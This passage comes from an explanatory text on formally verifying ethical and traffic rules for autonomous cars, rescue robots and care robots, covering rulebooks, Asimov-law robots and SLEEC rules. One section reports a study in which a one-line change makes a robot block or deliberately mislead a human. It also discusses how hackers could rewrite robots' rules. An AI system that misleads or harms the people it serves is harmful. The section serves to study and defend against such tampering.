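RSS defines these with equations. Its safe following distance is more cautious than the one above because it assumes that the follower might accelerate throughout its reaction time. With an acceleration of 2 m/s² and the other values unchanged, the distance increases from 33.75 m to 39.1 m. Loos and her co-authors used the same worst case for cruise control.

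Rizaldi and Althoff argue that if a car provably follows every traffic rule, nobody can hold it responsible for a collision. RSS likewise sets out what a car must do to be blameless. Critics cited by Sogokon and colleagues object that RSS concentrates on not causing accidents rather than on avoiding them. The fifth rule partly answers this objection by requiring the car to prevent accidents that would be somebody else's fault, but it does not cover a case where the car can avoid one accident only by causing a much milder one. Maierhofer and colleagues add that RSS has no legal basis, because its designers did not derive it from any country's law. A court could find that a car kept every RSS distance and still drove without due care.

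### When two rules cannot both hold

Traffic rules often conflict. For example, the only way around a broken-down van may be to cross a solid line. Similarly, a car waiting at a red light may be able to make way for an ambulance behind it only by edging over the stop line. German law requires drivers to clear a path at once for an ambulance with its siren on, but the formula for red lights forbids crossing the line while the light is red, so no program can satisfy both rules in this case.

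Rizaldi and Althoff handled part of this with a "metarule" that exempts emergency vehicles from every rule except the duty to avoid damage, but it does not exempt other cars that are in their way.

Censi, Slutsky and colleagues (2019), in *Liability, Ethics, and Culture-Aware Behavior Specification using Rulebooks*, described a more general method used at the self-driving company nuTonomy. A rulebook is a set of rules with priorities between them. Each rule has a measure of how badly a possible outcome violates it. For a speed limit, this can be the excess speed multiplied by the time spent above the limit, so a car that has to speed for a moment will still keep the violation small. One outcome is at least as good as another if, for every rule it violates more, there is a higher-ranked rule that it violates less.

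Unlike the total ranking in an Ethan policy, a rulebook may leave two rules unranked. In one of the published examples, an obstacle partly blocks a lane and the car has four possible paths:

| Path | Blocked | Too close to the obstacle | Crosses the lane line |
|---|---|---|---|
| A: straight on | Yes | Yes | No |
| B: squeeze past within the lane | No | Yes | No |
| C: swing out | No | No | Yes |
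| D: swing out further | No | No | Yes |

The rulebook gives the highest priority to not being blocked. Clearance from the obstacle and keeping to the lane come next, with no priority between them, and a short path comes last. A is therefore the worst, because it leaves the car blocked. C beats D because it is shorter. B cannot be compared with C or D, because it violates the clearance rule while they violate the lane rule. The car may take either B or C.

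Censi and colleagues see this as an advantage, because it leaves engineers free to settle details that nobody cares about. But a missing priority can also mean that people care and have not agreed. If the obstacle is a cyclist, the choice between passing too close and crossing the line matters a great deal, and the rulebook leaves it to whoever writes the planner. A formal proof would show that the car never picks a path when a strictly better one is available under the rulebook. That proof would hold even if the engineers filled the gap badly.

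They also proved that three changes to a rulebook never reverse an existing preference: adding a priority between two unranked rules, merging two rules of equal rank, and adding a new rule below all the others. A regulator could publish a national rulebook, and manufacturers could refine it in these ways without overturning any of its decisions. The guarantee doesn't cover new rules added anywhere above the bottom.

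Rulebooks can express RSS's concern with fault by ranking collisions that the car causes as worse than collisions that others cause. In the published example, a car that cannot stop hits an object in its own lane instead of swerving into an oncoming vehicle. The same ranking would make a car hit a pedestrian who had run out in front of it rather than scrape the side of an oncoming van. Designers could prevent this by putting harm to people first, for example with a separate rule, suggested by Censi and colleagues, that measures the energy a collision transfers to human bodies. The formalism accepts either order, so whether fault matters more than injury must be decided outside it.

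### Digital highway codes

By the mid-2020s researchers had formalised rules for motorways, junctions, overtaking and dual carriageways (the last in Esterle, Gressenbuch and Knoll's *Formalizing Traffic Rules for Machine Interpretability*, 2020), but each group used its own predicates and thresholds. One way to resolve these differences is an official code that machines can read. *Towards a Digital Highway Code using Formal Modelling and Verification* (2022) sets out a method for producing one. It turns each rule into a diagram of the steps a driver goes through, and then into a timed automaton, a state machine with clocks like the platoon model in Uppaal. *Integrating Formal Verification and Simulation-based Assertion Checking in a Corroborative V&V Process* (2022) describes the logic behind the diagrams, which can express spatial facts such as "there is a free gap directly in front of this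 car".

The most useful part of the plan is to run the automata for different rules side by side and look for conflicts. This could reveal the conflict between stopping at a red light and making way for an ambulance before any car encountered it on the road, but it would not determine which rule should take priority.

Newer work deals with degrees of compliance and with probabilities. The survey *Integrating Legal and Logical Specifications in Perception, Prediction, and Planning* (2025) notes that some temporal logics can measure by how much a car meets or breaks a rule. If the required gap is 33.75 m, a car following at 40 m has a margin of 6.25 m, and a car following at 30 m has a margin of −3.75 m. A planner can use this margin to correct the gap before the car breaks the rule. *Risk-Aware Rulebooks for Multi-Objective Trajectory Evaluation under Uncertainty* (2026) extends rulebooks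 to uncertain outcomes. Remote risks are a problem here, as they were for Ethan, because under strict priority a one-in-a-billion increase in the chance of a collision outweighs any number of crossed lines.

### The stopped school buses

American school bus rules are among the clearest traffic laws. In Texas, a driver who approaches a stopped school bus with its signals on must stop before reaching it. The driver may not continue until the bus moves, the bus driver waves the car past, or the signals are turned off.

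In September 2025 a driverless taxi belonging to Waymo, Google's sister company, drove around a stopped school bus in Atlanta while children were getting off. The bus had its red lights flashing and its stop arm out. The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration opened an investigation the following month, and the school district in Austin, Texas, reported about 20 similar cases. The district reported more cases after Waymo updated its software, and in December Waymo recalled more than 3,000 cars to change the software again. The National Transportation Safety Board opened its own investigation in January 2026.

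Waymo is not known to have written this rule in temporal logic, but trying to do so shows how many ways there are to get it wrong. The obvious formula is

□(signalsOn ⇒ ◇ still)

A car that stops for the bus and then drives around it satisfies this formula, and the Atlanta car, by the regulator's account, did stop at first. The rule has to cover how long the car waits:

□(signalsOn ⇒ (¬pass W (busMoves ∨ wavedOn ∨ signalsOff)))

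The car does not pass unless the bus moves, its driver waves the car on or the signals go off.

The bus rule also has to rank near the top of the rulebook. A planner treats a stopped bus as an obstacle in the lane, and the rulebook with the four paths ranks getting past an obstacle above everything else. If a designer added the bus rule at the bottom, where it could not change any earlier decision, the car would drive around the bus every time. With the rule near the top, the designer has to check the earlier decisions again.

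Finally, the car has to know that the signals are on. Waymo said that the Atlanta car had come out of a driveway partly blocked by the bus and could not see the lights or the stop sign from there. An agent proved to wait whenever it believes the signals are on would have driven past as well. As with the Cruise car, a rule that depends on an easier belief would be safer:

□(B stoppedSchoolBus ⇒ (¬pass W (B signalsOff ∨ B busMoves ∨ B wavedOn)))

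Here the car waits for any stopped school bus until it has positive evidence that it may go. A large yellow bus is easier to recognise than a stop arm seen from the wrong side. The drawback is that the car would sometimes wait behind an empty bus parked at the kerb, with no one there to signal it to go.

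## Robots that predict harm to people and step in

A car can obey most traffic rules by slowing down or waiting, but neither helps a person who is about to walk into a hole. Under Isaac Asimov's first law of robotics, from a 1942 short story, a robot must not injure a human being or let one come to harm by failing to act. To follow the second half of the law, a robot has to predict what will happen to a person if it does nothing and compare that with what will happen if it steps in.

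In *Towards an Ethical Robot*, Winfield, Blum and Liu (2014) describe a small robot they built that compares the predicted results of its possible actions. Its consequence engine simulates each action, along with the movements of anyone nearby, and a separate rule then picks an action from the results.

### Scoring each action

In one example, a robot and a person are both heading for a hole. The engine rates the danger of each outcome as 0 for safe, 4 for a low-speed collision and 10 for falling in.

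| Robot's action | Robot's score | Person's score |
|---|---|---|
| Ahead left | 0 | 10 |
| Straight ahead | 10 | 10 |
| Ahead right | 4 | 4 |
| Stand still | 0 | 10 |

A robot that considered only its own safety would turn left or stand still. Under the researchers' rule, the robot takes the action that is least dangerous for the person. If she is equally safe whatever it does, it takes the action that is safest for itself. Here it moves ahead and to the right and bumps into her before she reaches the hole.

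The experiments used e-pucks, small wheeled robots. Robot A had the consequence engine, and robot H played the human. The hole was a 60-centimetre square that existed only in A's software, so H could not detect it. H avoided obstacles, so A could divert it by getting in its way. An overhead camera system tracked both robots, and a laptop ran A's simulations. The simulator ran 600 times faster than real time, so in each half-second cycle it could simulate ten seconds ahead for each of about 30 possible destinations.

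With 30 destinations, the researchers needed a formula instead of a hand-written table. The formula scored each destination by how close it was to A's goal and, with more weight, how close it was to anybody in danger. A went to the destination with the highest total.

### One person in danger, then two

A avoided the hole every time when it was alone in the arena. When H headed for the hole, A left its route, deflected H and continued to its goal every time. Winfield and colleagues do not say how many runs these two trials had.

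In the third trial, a second "human", H2, started at the same distance from the hole as H. A saved at least one of them in 19 of 33 runs (about 58%) and both in 3 (9%). In one of the failures, A detected danger to both after 5.7 seconds but could not choose between them, and by 10.5 seconds it was too late to save either.

A's successes depended on small random differences in where and when the robots started, which sometimes led the engine to detect danger to one "human" first and send A to help it. The engine also starts afresh every half second, with no memory of its last choice. This is useful with one human, because the prediction errors shrink as A gets closer, but it probably made things worse with two in equal danger, since A had no reason to stick with the one it had started towards.

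Winfield and colleagues decided against adding a tie-breaking rule because they thought such a rule should come from ethics, not engineering. That is a reasonable division of labour, but leaving the rule out was also a choice, and because of it A saved nobody in 14 runs. If A had tossed a coin and stuck to the result, it would have treated both humans alike and very likely saved more of them.

### Replacing the sum with a ranking

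These trials could not show that the robot always takes the most ethical option. Its weighted sums were also hard to model check, because arbitrary numbers produce an enormous number of states. In *Towards Verifiably Ethical Robot Behaviour*, Dennis, Fisher and Winfield therefore rebuilt the consequence engine in a form that AJPF could check. They built the prototype in less than a week.

The new engine has a list of who matters most, with humans first and the robot second. It works through the list, discarding actions as it goes:

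1. For each action, it adds up the severity of everything predicted to happen to humans, and keeps only the actions with the lowest total.
2. Among those, it does the same for the robot.
3. From whatever is left, the robot takes the action that brings it closest to its goal.

No benefit to the robot can now outweigh harm to a human. The researchers point out that suitable weights could produce the same behaviour, so the advantage of a ranking is that it is easier to check. The first step still adds up harm scores. With the scores from 2014, three people bumped at low speed (12) count as worse than one person in the hole (10).

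To keep the number of states finite, they replaced the arena with a grid of five squares by five, with the hole in the middle. At each step the robot could move to any square, and each of two humans had a 50% chance of moving towards the hole. AJPF proved that the robot always reaches its goal. It could not prove that no human ever falls in, because sometimes the hole lay between the robot and the human. The researchers proved a conditional version instead:

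□((B danger(h1) ∧ B pathTo(h1)) ⇒ □¬B inHole(h1))

If the robot ever believes that the first human is in danger and that it has a safe path to them, it never afterwards believes that they have fallen in. The printed formula closes its bracket too early, so the first □ covers only the "if" part. This is the same mistake as in the linen robot example in the first section, and it would make the property much weaker. The version above follows the explanation printed with the formula, which presumably describes the property that was checked.

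The same property held for the second human, which surprised the researchers because the robot should have had to abandon one human if both set off at once. But whenever both did, the hole was between the robot and the second human, so there was no safe path and the formula did not require the robot to act. The robot was in that position because its first move was always to the far corner, the closest it could safely get to its goal.

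The team then exported the model to PRISM to calculate probabilities. The first human never falls in, and the second falls in with probability 0.71875. A reader who saw only the two proved formulas would think the robot protects both humans equally well. The engine simulates one action at a time, so it cannot account for how a harmless move now may leave the robot with only bad options later. The researchers list this as one of its limits.

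These probabilities also differ a lot from the laboratory results, in which the robot often saved nobody. The researchers attribute the difference to the crude grid, where the robot can cross the arena in one step and the humans move at random instead of steadily.

They then checked the engine without any grid. The environment offered it four unnamed actions, and attached to each any combination of four outcomes: the human falls, the robot falls, the human has a collision, the robot has a collision. That gives 16 possibilities per action and 16⁴, or 65,536, for all four. They published no state counts. One of the properties they proved was

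□((B selected(a1) ∧ B humanFalls(a1)) ⇒ (B humanFalls(a2) ∧ B humanFalls(a3) ∧ B humanFalls(a4)))

The engine selects an action that lets the human fall only if it predicts that every other action would too. Under a similar property, if the selected action makes the robot fall, each alternative makes the robot fall, makes the human fall or makes the human collide with something. This second property has a gap like the one in the Ethan formulas for aircraft. The properties would still hold if a faulty engine made the robot bump the human and fall into the hole when the robot could have only bumped the human.

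### Asimov's laws on a humanoid robot

Vanderelst and Winfield, in *An architecture for ethical robots inspired by the simulation theory of cognition* (2017), moved the design to the NAO, a 60-centimetre humanoid robot, and gave it all three of Asimov's laws. The second law requires a robot to obey humans unless that breaks the first, and the third requires it to protect itself unless that breaks either of the others. The robot still reduced every prediction to a single number. Bremner, Dennis and colleagues, in *On Proactive, Transparent and Verifiable Ethical Reasoning for Robots* (2019), replaced the number with a BDI agent. They used Asimov's laws as a test code of ethics because they are simple and well known, but did not recommend them for real robots.

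The agent prefers the task that leaves the human further from danger. If two tasks tie, it prefers the one that better carries out the robot's orders, and if they tie again, the one that is safer for the robot. Two tasks tie on safety when both keep the human, or the robot, further from danger than a set threshold. Because the threshold is fixed, the agent cannot prefer task A to B, B to C, and C to A, as happened with the aircraft that ignored small differences in probability.

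If all the robot's ordinary options would leave the human too close to danger, a planner adds three more, each a point on the human's predicted path where the robot could get in the way. The first is the earliest point the robot can reach in time.

The team demonstrated the design in an arena with a dangerous object, A, and a safe one, B. A second NAO played the human.

| Experiment | "Human" walks to | Robot's goal | What the robot did |
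|---|---|---|---|
| Self-preservation | Nowhere | A | Went to B instead |
| Obedience | Nowhere | A, as ordered | Went to A |
| Save the human | A | B | Blocked the human, then went to B |
| Save the human and obey | A | A, as ordered | Blocked the human, then went to A |
| Save the human, extra rules | A | B | Blocked the human closer to A, then went to B |

Each row describes a single trial, which the researchers call representative of several. The extra rules in the last row concern how likely a rescue is to work. For example, when the human is still far from danger, the robot prefers an interception point where it can arrive early and wait. To fit this experiment into the arena, the team reduced the danger threshold from 1.5 metres to 1 metre, so the robot let the human get closer to A even though its laws stayed the same. They acknowledge that thresholds like this are part of the robot's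 ethics.

For the proof, software translated the agent's Python code into a model that AJPF could read. AJPF then tried every possible result of comparing the tasks under each law. Write better₁(t2, t1) for "task 2 is better than task 1 under the first law", and similarly for the other laws. The three properties were:

□(B current(t1) ⇒ ¬better₁(t2, t1))

□((B current(t1) ∧ better₂(t2, t1)) ⇒ better₁(t1, t2))

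□((B current(t1) ∧ better₃(t2, t1)) ⇒ (better₁(t1, t2) ∨ better₂(t1, t2)))

The printed versions of the first and third properties have some symbols swapped, so the descriptions here follow the researchers' explanations. Under the third property, the robot picks a task that is worse for its own safety only if that task is better for the human or closer to its orders. Together, the properties fully determine how two tasks are ranked, which the 2015 version did not, because the chosen task must be the better one under the highest-priority law on which the two differ.

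| Tasks compared | States | Time per property |
|---|---|---|
| Two | 1,192 | 43 to 52 seconds |
| Three, no assumptions | Not finished | Stopped after a week |
| Three, consistent comparisons only | 1,708,076 | 64 to 76 hours |

With three tasks, the checker also explored impossible cases, such as task 1 being safer than task 2, task 2 safer than task 3, and task 3 safer than task 1. For a single law, three comparisons with three possible results each give 27 patterns, 8 of which are inconsistent in this way. When the comparisons were circular, the agent found no best task and selected nothing, so AJPF quickly refuted a fourth property, that the robot eventually selects some task. That property matters because a robot that never selects anything satisfies the other three. The team then added the assumption that all comparisons are consistent, argued for it informally, and proved all four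 properties.

In 2024, Dennis and Fisher summarised the earlier result as showing that if the robot selects a task that violates the third law, every other available task violates the first or second law. Strictly, another task might violate neither of those laws but be even more dangerous for the robot. They add that they did not validate the ranking against the values of the people affected.

### What the proof takes from the simulator

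AJPF receives the results of the comparisons and does not check how the robot computed them. If the simulator's prediction is wrong, the agent acts on a false belief, as the Cruise car did.

The simulator uses a very simple model of a person, who walks in a straight line to whichever object is closest to her direction of travel, doesn't know which objects are dangerous, and stops if the robot comes within half a metre. The NAO playing the human was programmed to behave this way. A real person might step around the robot. She might also know what she is walking towards, such as a hot stove she is about to use, in which case the robot would be getting in her way.

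Dennis and Fisher (2018), in *Practical Challenges in Explicit Ethical Machine Reasoning*, point out that simulating movement can reveal a collision but not a threat to someone's freedom or privacy. In their example, a support robot whose user smokes at home might check that she knows the risks and then leave her alone. They propose an architecture with a separate specialised reasoner for each kind of concern and a central arbiter that weighs their findings, so that researchers could verify the arbiter separately.

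The proof also does not cover how good the options are. Bremner and colleagues admit that their planner's rule of thumb is unlikely to produce the best plans. The planner's options are all places to walk to, so the robot cannot choose to shout a warning, which most people would try first.

The model also does not represent time. The robot reconsidered its choice about once a second, a rate the team found by trial and error. This was fast enough because the "human" moved at 2 centimetres a second, half the robot's speed. A real person walks at about 1.4 metres a second, so she would cross almost all of the 1.5-metre danger zone between decisions. The robot would also be too slow to catch her.

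Researchers have several ways to narrow these gaps. Bremner and colleagues describe a method that turns a proof's assumptions into a monitor, which can detect during operation when the world no longer matches them. Winfield (2018), in *Experiments in Artificial Theory of Mind*, proposes using simulation to predict what other people will do. Grandi and colleagues' hospital robot (2022) needs no simulator, and the risk-aware rulebooks of 2026 allow for uncertain predictions.

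### The same robot with one line changed

A robot that can predict harm to a person can also use that prediction for other purposes. *The Dark Side of Ethical Robots* (Vanderelst and Winfield, 2016) demonstrated this with a guessing game between two NAO robots, one of which played a human. The floor had two buttons, one of which was correct. The robot knew which one, but the "human" did not. The robot could do nothing, walk to either button or point at either button, and it assumed that the human would follow its pointing.

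It scored each option by how far from the wrong button the players would end up. Changing one line of code changed whose result counted:

| Version | Score | Human heads for the correct button | Human heads for the wrong button |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ethical | Human's result | Does nothing | Points to the correct one |
| Competitive | Robot's own result | Gets there first and blocks her | Goes to the correct one itself |
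| Aggressive | Minus the human's result | Points to the wrong one | Does nothing |

The researchers ran each of the six cases three times. In the 2018 conference version, they call the result "hardly surprising", since helping and harming require the same predictions. They worry about dishonest manufacturers, owners who can adjust the settings, and most of all hackers who change the rules for a whole fleet of cars. They conclude that it may be unwise to put explicit ethical reasoning into safety-critical robots, because an attacker could change a robot's conduct by rewriting a few rules.

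This concentration makes the robot easier to attack but also easier to check. If somebody reversed the first comparison in the Asimov robot, so that it preferred tasks that leave the human closer to danger, AJPF would find a counterexample to the first property. With two tasks, the check takes about a minute. As with the aircraft policy whose ranks were reversed, the check works only if the properties are written independently of the program. Here they must also be stored where the attacker cannot edit them.

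A proof also applies only to the program that was checked, so it no longer covers the robot's software if a hacker changes the rules after the robot has left the factory. Vanderelst and Winfield suggest that the robot could confirm its rules with a secure server, though they doubt that this would stop a determined attacker. In 2016 they proposed disabling the robot if the confirmation fails, but in 2018 they proposed disabling only its ethical rules. Either would stop a hacked robot from using those rules against people, but the robot could no longer intercept the person walking towards the hole.

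## Care robots and rules agreed with the people they affect

Asimov's laws cover safety and obedience, but a robot that works in someone's home also needs rules for everyday matters, such as when to interrupt, what to mention and whom to tell. The person who lives there will have views on what those rules should be.

The University of Hertfordshire runs a three-bedroom suburban house for research on care robots. More than 50 sensors detect, for example, whether the fridge door is open or someone is sitting on the sofa. One of the robots is the Care-O-bot, a "robot butler" with an arm, a tray and a synthetic voice. It chose what to do using a database of 31 rules, each pairing conditions with a list of actions.

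### The fridge, the doorbell and the medicine

Webster, Dixon and colleagues (2014), in *Formal Verification of an Autonomous Personal Robotic Assistant*, rewrote the 31 rules in Brahms, a language for modelling teams of people and machines. Software then translated the result for the model checker Spin. The model covered an afternoon from noon to 6 pm, during which the resident could change rooms, watch television, send the robot to another room or do nothing. Spin proved four properties, in 20 to 31 seconds each:

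- If the robot believes that the resident has sent it to the kitchen, it eventually believes that it is there.
- The same holds for the sofa.
- If someone is on the sofa and the television is on, the robot eventually comes over and asks whether they would like to watch together.
- At 5 pm, the robot eventually believes that the resident's medicine is due.

The medicine property is weaker than the original requirement that the robot should remind the resident. A robot that believed the medicine was due but said nothing would satisfy the formula.

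Dixon, Webster and colleagues modelled the same robot in *The fridge door is open*, this time translating the rules by hand for the model checker NuSMV. Unlike the first model, this one includes each behaviour's priority, from 0 to 90, and has some behaviours stop if a more important one becomes due. It also lets any sensor change at any moment. In the first model the doorbell never rang, and only one behaviour could become due at a time.

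The fridge alert has priority 60, and nothing can interrupt it. If the door has been open for more than 30 seconds and the robot has not yet told the resident, the robot drives to the living room and announces that the door is open. Answering the doorbell has priority 70. The team checked seven properties:

| Property | Result |
|---|---|
| If the fridge is open and the resident does not know, the robot eventually goes to the living room and says so | False |
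| The same, once the robot has selected the fridge alert as its next behaviour | True |
| If the resident sends the robot to the kitchen, it eventually gets there | False |
| The same, if the robot also selects the trip at some point | False |
| If someone is on the sofa, the television is on and the robot has had no goal of watching it for an hour, it eventually comes over and suggests watching | False |
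| If the robot starts to raise its tray, the tray eventually goes up and the robot then records this | True |
| If a fridge alert becomes due during a trip to the kitchen, the trip stops at the next step, unless the tray is moving | True |

The team could not prove any of the four earlier properties in the new model. The robot's rules had not changed, so the earlier proofs had depended on the house being unusually quiet. Model size is a poor guide to which result to trust. The second model allowed many more events than the first but had only 130,593 reachable states, compared with at least 652,573, because the hand translation avoided the overhead of Brahms and left out short delays.

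A property can be false even when the robot behaves acceptably. Suppose the doorbell rings while the fridge is open. The robot goes to the door, and meanwhile the resident shuts the fridge. The robot then has nothing to announce, but this execution violates the first formula in the table. A provable version would need further assumptions, such as the fridge staying open and the doorbell eventually stopping.

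The priorities are more worrying. The 5 pm medicine behaviour has priority 50 and can be interrupted, so an open fridge cuts it off. The robot may well return to the medicine afterwards, but a doctor would probably have given the medicine the higher priority. Dixon and colleagues distinguish safety, the subject of standards for personal care robots, from trustworthiness, which includes not doing anything people would find unpleasant or unfriendly. Model checking can show what a set of priorities leads to, but the resident should judge whether the priorities suit them.

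### Rules that residents add

Residents can also teach the robot new behaviours, and each addition may change what the old ones do. *CRutoN*, by Gainer, Dixon and colleagues, automated the translation that Dixon's team had done by hand, so a model checker could in principle run again after every change. But a resident would have to make sense of a counterexample, which is a long list of states. Koay, Webster and colleagues (2021) judged this too complex for users and built a simpler check that compares the rules directly, described in *Use and usability of software verification methods to detect behaviour interference*.

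Write P(b) for the set of conditions of behaviour b, and π(b) for its priority. Behaviour b₁ *overrides* b₂ if

P(b₁) ⊆ P(b₂) and π(b₁) > π(b₂).

A rule never runs if a higher-priority rule's conditions hold whenever its own do. In the published example, the robot already has a rule with priority 30 that sends it to the kitchen if the fridge is open. Someone adds a rule with priority 10 that sends it to the sofa to tell the person sitting there that the fridge is open. The new rule will never run, because the kitchen rule also applies whenever the fridge is open. If the two priorities were equal, either rule might run, which the researchers call interference.

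The override test is quick and easy to explain, but it compares rules only in pairs. Suppose the robot has two rules with priority 20, one for when the fridge is open and the sofa is occupied, and one for when the fridge is open and the sofa is empty. A resident adds a rule with priority 10 to flash a light whenever the fridge is open. Whenever the fridge is open, one of the older rules applies, so the light never flashes. Neither older rule overrides the new one under the definition, because each has a condition that the new rule lacks, so the test misses a problem that a model checker would find.

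Twenty people aged 26 to 69 tried the system by teaching the robot behaviours from written instructions. Some of these behaviours caused interference, and the system warned participants and suggested remedies. The researchers report that the warnings helped people understand the problem and that technical background made no significant difference, though a study of 20 people could have detected only a large difference. None of the participants lived in the house, so they did not experience the rules they had made in daily life.

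### Starting from values

The Care-O-bot researchers started from a working rule database and asked what followed from it. A group centred on the University of York started from the values of the people affected. In 2022 Townsend and colleagues proposed SLEEC rules, which take their name from social, legal, ethical, empathetic and cultural concerns. The method has four steps:

1. List the principles that matter in the setting, such as privacy, dignity, autonomy, doing good and avoiding harm.
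2. Go through what the robot can do, and write a basic rule wherever one of its abilities touches a principle.
3. Take the rules to stakeholders and experts, who look for missing concerns and for conflicts. For a care robot, these would be people such as nurses, lawyers, ethicists and patients.
4. Add exceptions or further rules, and repeat until nobody raises a new concern.

Each rule has a trigger and a response, sometimes with a time limit, and may have a series of "unless" clauses that replace the response in particular circumstances.

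*Runtime Enforcement for Operationalizing Ethics in Autonomous Systems* includes a complete rule set of this form. The robot is a humanoid in a rehabilitation centre for people with diabetes, where it leads exercise sessions, brings meals and calls staff. Nine rules govern its conduct. The one for mealtimes is, in paraphrase:

- If the patient is not ready to eat, remind them,
- unless they are asleep, in which case wake them gently within five minutes, or else alert a nurse,
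- unless they are in REM sleep, in which case let them sleep and inform a nurse,
- unless they are at risk of hypoglycaemia (dangerously low blood sugar), in which case alert a nurse.

To translate the rule, call the trigger C₀, the three exceptions C₁ to C₃, and the responses O₀ to O₃. The researchers adopted a reading of "unless" that Troquard and colleagues had worked out in classical logic. In the notation used here, it gives

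□(C₀ ∧ ¬C₁ ⇒ O₀)

□(C₀ ∧ C₁ ∧ ¬C₂ ⇒ O₁)

□(C₀ ∧ C₁ ∧ C₂ ∧ ¬C₃ ⇒ O₂)

□(C₀ ∧ C₁ ∧ C₂ ∧ C₃ ⇒ O₃)

An exception therefore counts only if every exception before it also applies. For the mealtime rule, this means:

| Patient who is not ready | At risk of hypoglycaemia? | Response |
|---|---|---|
| Awake | Yes or no | Remind them to eat |
| Asleep, not in REM sleep | Yes or no | Wake them gently; alert a nurse if this takes over five minutes |
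| In REM sleep | No | Let them sleep and inform a nurse |
| In REM sleep | Yes | Alert a nurse |

Most nurses who read the English rule would expect the last exception to cover every patient at risk, but in the translation it covers only those in REM sleep. The robot also receives readings from the patient's smartwatch and can alert staff to anomalies, but the rule itself doesn't provide the protection it appears to. A separate rule, "if the patient is at risk of hypoglycaemia, alert a nurse", would provide it.

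The exercise rule has the same structure. When a patient stops early, the robot first encourages them. If it has already done so, it asks on its screen whether they want to rest, stop or continue. An exception for physical problems, which suspends the session and calls a nurse, applies only after that. The researchers defend this order as proportionate, since it keeps the robot from calling a nurse whenever someone lacks motivation, and they leave severe problems to the robot's ordinary program. But the first exception does not cover a patient who finishes all the repetitions and is then in pain, so the robot shows the next exercise after a minute's rest.

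### Repairing the door rule

The method worked better for the rule on starting a session. The robot greets the patient and begins, but if the patient cares about privacy, it closes the door first. An early version made an exception for physical discomfort, which two of the academic experts who reviewed the rules helped revise. Now, if the room is warm, which the program defines as 26°C or more, the robot asks permission to keep the door open.

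Two further rules cover the patient's answer. If the patient agrees, the session starts with the door open. If the patient refuses, the robot closes the door and alerts a nurse, and the session does not start. The patient now settles the clash between heat and privacy, which the earlier text left to the robot.

However, the final exception in the published wording mistakenly tells the robot to do nothing if it has *not* asked for permission. The researchers presumably meant "if it has already asked". As written, the robot asks only if it has already asked, so if a patient wants privacy in a warm room, the session never begins. The researchers' tests would not reveal this mistake, because they set every condition at random, including whether the robot had asked, and did not follow the robot from one moment to the next.

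Software can look for conflicts between rules. The researchers' tool, ASMETA, flags rules that can never apply and rules that set the same value in two different ways. For conflicts of meaning, someone writes down which actions are incompatible, for example

□¬(openDoor ∧ closeDoor)

and the tool runs the rules on randomly chosen inputs and watches for a violation. The researchers report no conflict found this way. This particular formula could hardly fail, because none of the nine published rules opens a door.

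A more serious conflict is easy to construct from the published rules. During a training session, a patient with low blood sugar stops early and asks for something to eat. The food rule requires the robot to hand over an approved snack and inform the nurse. The exercise rule requires it to encourage the patient to carry on. Both rules apply at once, and exercise usually lowers blood sugar further. The tool could detect this if somebody added

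□¬(encourage ∧ giveSnack)

but thinking of that pair takes someone who knows about diabetes.

The rule is also harder to repair than it looks. If the designers add "unless the patient has low blood sugar, in which case suspend the session" to the end of the exercise rule, the exception applies only to patients who have already been encouraged and have physical problems. If they put it first, the later exceptions depend on it, and the robot encourages only patients with low blood sugar. The designers can fix the rule by restricting its trigger to patients whose blood sugar is not low and writing a separate rule that suspends the session for the others.

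Other tools are meant to catch conflicts before anyone builds the robot. SLEEC-TK, by Yaman and colleagues, uses a formal language that includes time to check rule sets for errors and compare a robot's design with the rules. LEGOS-SLEEC, by Kolyakov and colleagues, helps people from different professions write rules together and debug inconsistencies.

### Enforcing the rules while the robot works

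The 2026 system, SLEEC@run.time, runs alongside the robot's own software. Whenever a relevant condition changes, it turns the sensor readings into yes-or-no facts, works out which responses the rules now require, and passes them to the robot. The robot carries out these responses before anything else it had planned. Its own software can use any method for planning, including machine learning.

The researchers ran 750 test cases with random conditions, and the system chose the expected response in all of them. This is good evidence that the program matches the formal rules, but not that the rules are right, because the researchers worked out the expected responses from the same reading of "unless". Under that reading, the expected response for the awake patient at risk of hypoglycaemia would be a reminder to eat.

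The system is fast enough. Responses reached the robot in 76 milliseconds on average and 104 at most, including under 2 milliseconds to evaluate the rules. The researchers also tested 110 artificially generated rule sets with up to 1,200 clauses, and found that evaluation time grew roughly with the square of the number of clauses. It stayed under about 300 milliseconds for sets of up to around 300 clauses, far more than the 39 rules in the largest published set they used for comparison.

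These tests used a small wheeled robot with simulated perception. The team demonstrated only the exercise rule on ARI, the humanoid. ARI doesn't yet enforce time limits, so the rule "wake them within five minutes, or else alert a nurse" has been modelled but not implemented on the robot. This is an important gap because alerting the nurse is the part of the rule that matters most for a sleeping patient.

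The design also lets staff upload a new rule set while the robot is running, without changing its other software. A centre could adapt the rules when a new patient arrives or a rule turns out to be wrong. None of the reported experiments did this. A change could come halfway through an exchange, for example when the robot has asked about the door and the new rules don't cover the answer. The team would also have to repeat its checks before each upload. Vanderelst and Winfield's warning about hackers also applies, since anyone who gains access to the upload can change the robot's ethical rules.

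### What becomes of privacy, autonomy and dignity

The published rule set marks each clause with a plus for every value it serves and a minus for every value it sacrifices. The clause for refusing food between meals, for example, has a plus for avoiding harm and minuses for autonomy and dignity. This unusual openness lets patients and staff object to specific trade-offs. The running program contains only conditions and responses, so the robot cannot reweigh the values in a case that nobody foresaw.

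Privacy loses the least when translated into rules for the robot, because much of it depends on facts that software can store. The robot shares training or medical data only if the patient has consented and the person asking is authorised. Otherwise, it refuses and explains why. But telling a visitor that "the patient did not consent" reveals something the patient may have wanted to keep private. None of the nine rules limits what the robot collects, although it uses a camera to watch patients exercise and receives their heart rate and glucose readings from the smartwatch.

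The robot's rules implement patient autonomy through questions and recorded preferences. The robot asks about the door and keeps quiet during exercise for patients who prefer silence. A patient who wants food outside their diet gets an explanation and the prescribed portions. They get a different approved dish only if their training results allow a change or they are particularly distressed. Competent adults can normally refuse hospital food whether or not they are distressed.

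Dignity is hard to match to an event that could trigger a rule. The instruction "wake them gently" requires a fixed routine for "gently", and a robot that lectured a patient about his diet in front of his visitors would break none of the nine rules. Designers could add a rule for visitors, but they have to list triggers in advance, whereas people usually notice an indignity when it happens. Interviewing patients after a few weeks of use would probably reveal more of these cases than another round of analysis.

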